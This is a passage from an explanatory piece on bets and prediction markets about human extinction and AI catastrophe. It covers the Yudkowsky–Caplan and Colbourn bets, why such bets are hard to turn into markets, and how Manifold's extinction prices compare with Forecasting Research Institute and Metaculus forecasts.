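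Neither 35% nor 50% should be read as Yudkowsky's estimate. Yudkowsky had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one. According to the bet's terms, Yudkowsky hoped to exploit Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He also warned in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

Interest matters less when the deadline is closer. In 2026 Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Caplan (2026) observes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that this doubles the money in under four years instead of 13. Even if Caplan could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the implied probability of the world ending before 2030 is about 40%.

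Colbourn had already made a much larger bet. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes how a donor named Vasco gave €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. Vasco could expect 5% a year from shares, so the bet would beat shares only if Vasco received at least 60% of the promised money. Vasco expected to receive 90%. On those figures, the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the risk of extinction below about one third. Vasco's own estimate was one in ten million a year, so readers can infer little about either side's beliefs from an accepted bet.

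Several commenters thought Colbourn had made a mistake. One calculated that borrowing €10,000 and repaying about €15,000 would achieve the same thing more cheaply. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend without a steady income, and that loans against cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and put the collateral at risk. Colbourn mainly wanted to show how serious the danger was and to fund PauseAI while it might still help. Another commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of belief when its real purpose is publicity. Mana-weighted polls have the same weakness, since participants can stake mana for publicity too.

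The design is also hard to turn into a market. An optimist who pays a stranger wants a guarantee of repayment, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the predicted disaster than if they had never bet. Colbourn considered using a house as security but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. These bets therefore depend on trust, so they happen between people with public reputations. Manifold's daily loans resemble an advance payment and don't require trust between traders, but the site also lends to optimists.

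### Whether these prices fit the extinction prices

A smaller disaster must be at least as likely as a larger one, so prices on the markets that can pay out should set an upper limit on the extinction prices. Yaqubali's 78% for a million deaths by 2100 is too high to be much of a limit. Dillard's extinction price of 14% would be consistent with it if about one in six of those disasters killed everyone.

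McDuck's 7% for a billion deaths before 2040 is more restrictive. Randall's 5% for extinction before 2030, from a few months earlier, is below it, but Yudkowsky's 13% is not. A billion deaths might also end Manifold, though, so the 7% could be too low for the same reason that extinction prices could be. It could also be inaccurate because the market has so few traders.

Forecasts from people who weren't betting are better evidence, because their rewards didn't depend on surviving. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, Dillard's market on human extinction stood at 14%.

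Metaculus forecasts in early 2025 implied a higher figure, a 13% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity this century. Manifold's price for extinction by 2100 was about the same at the time. Both numbers can be right only if nearly every AI catastrophe on that scale kills everyone, as Yudkowsky believes. Metaculus forecasters thought such a catastrophe had an even chance of killing most people, which puts the chance of extinction at no more than 6.6%, since some people could still survive.
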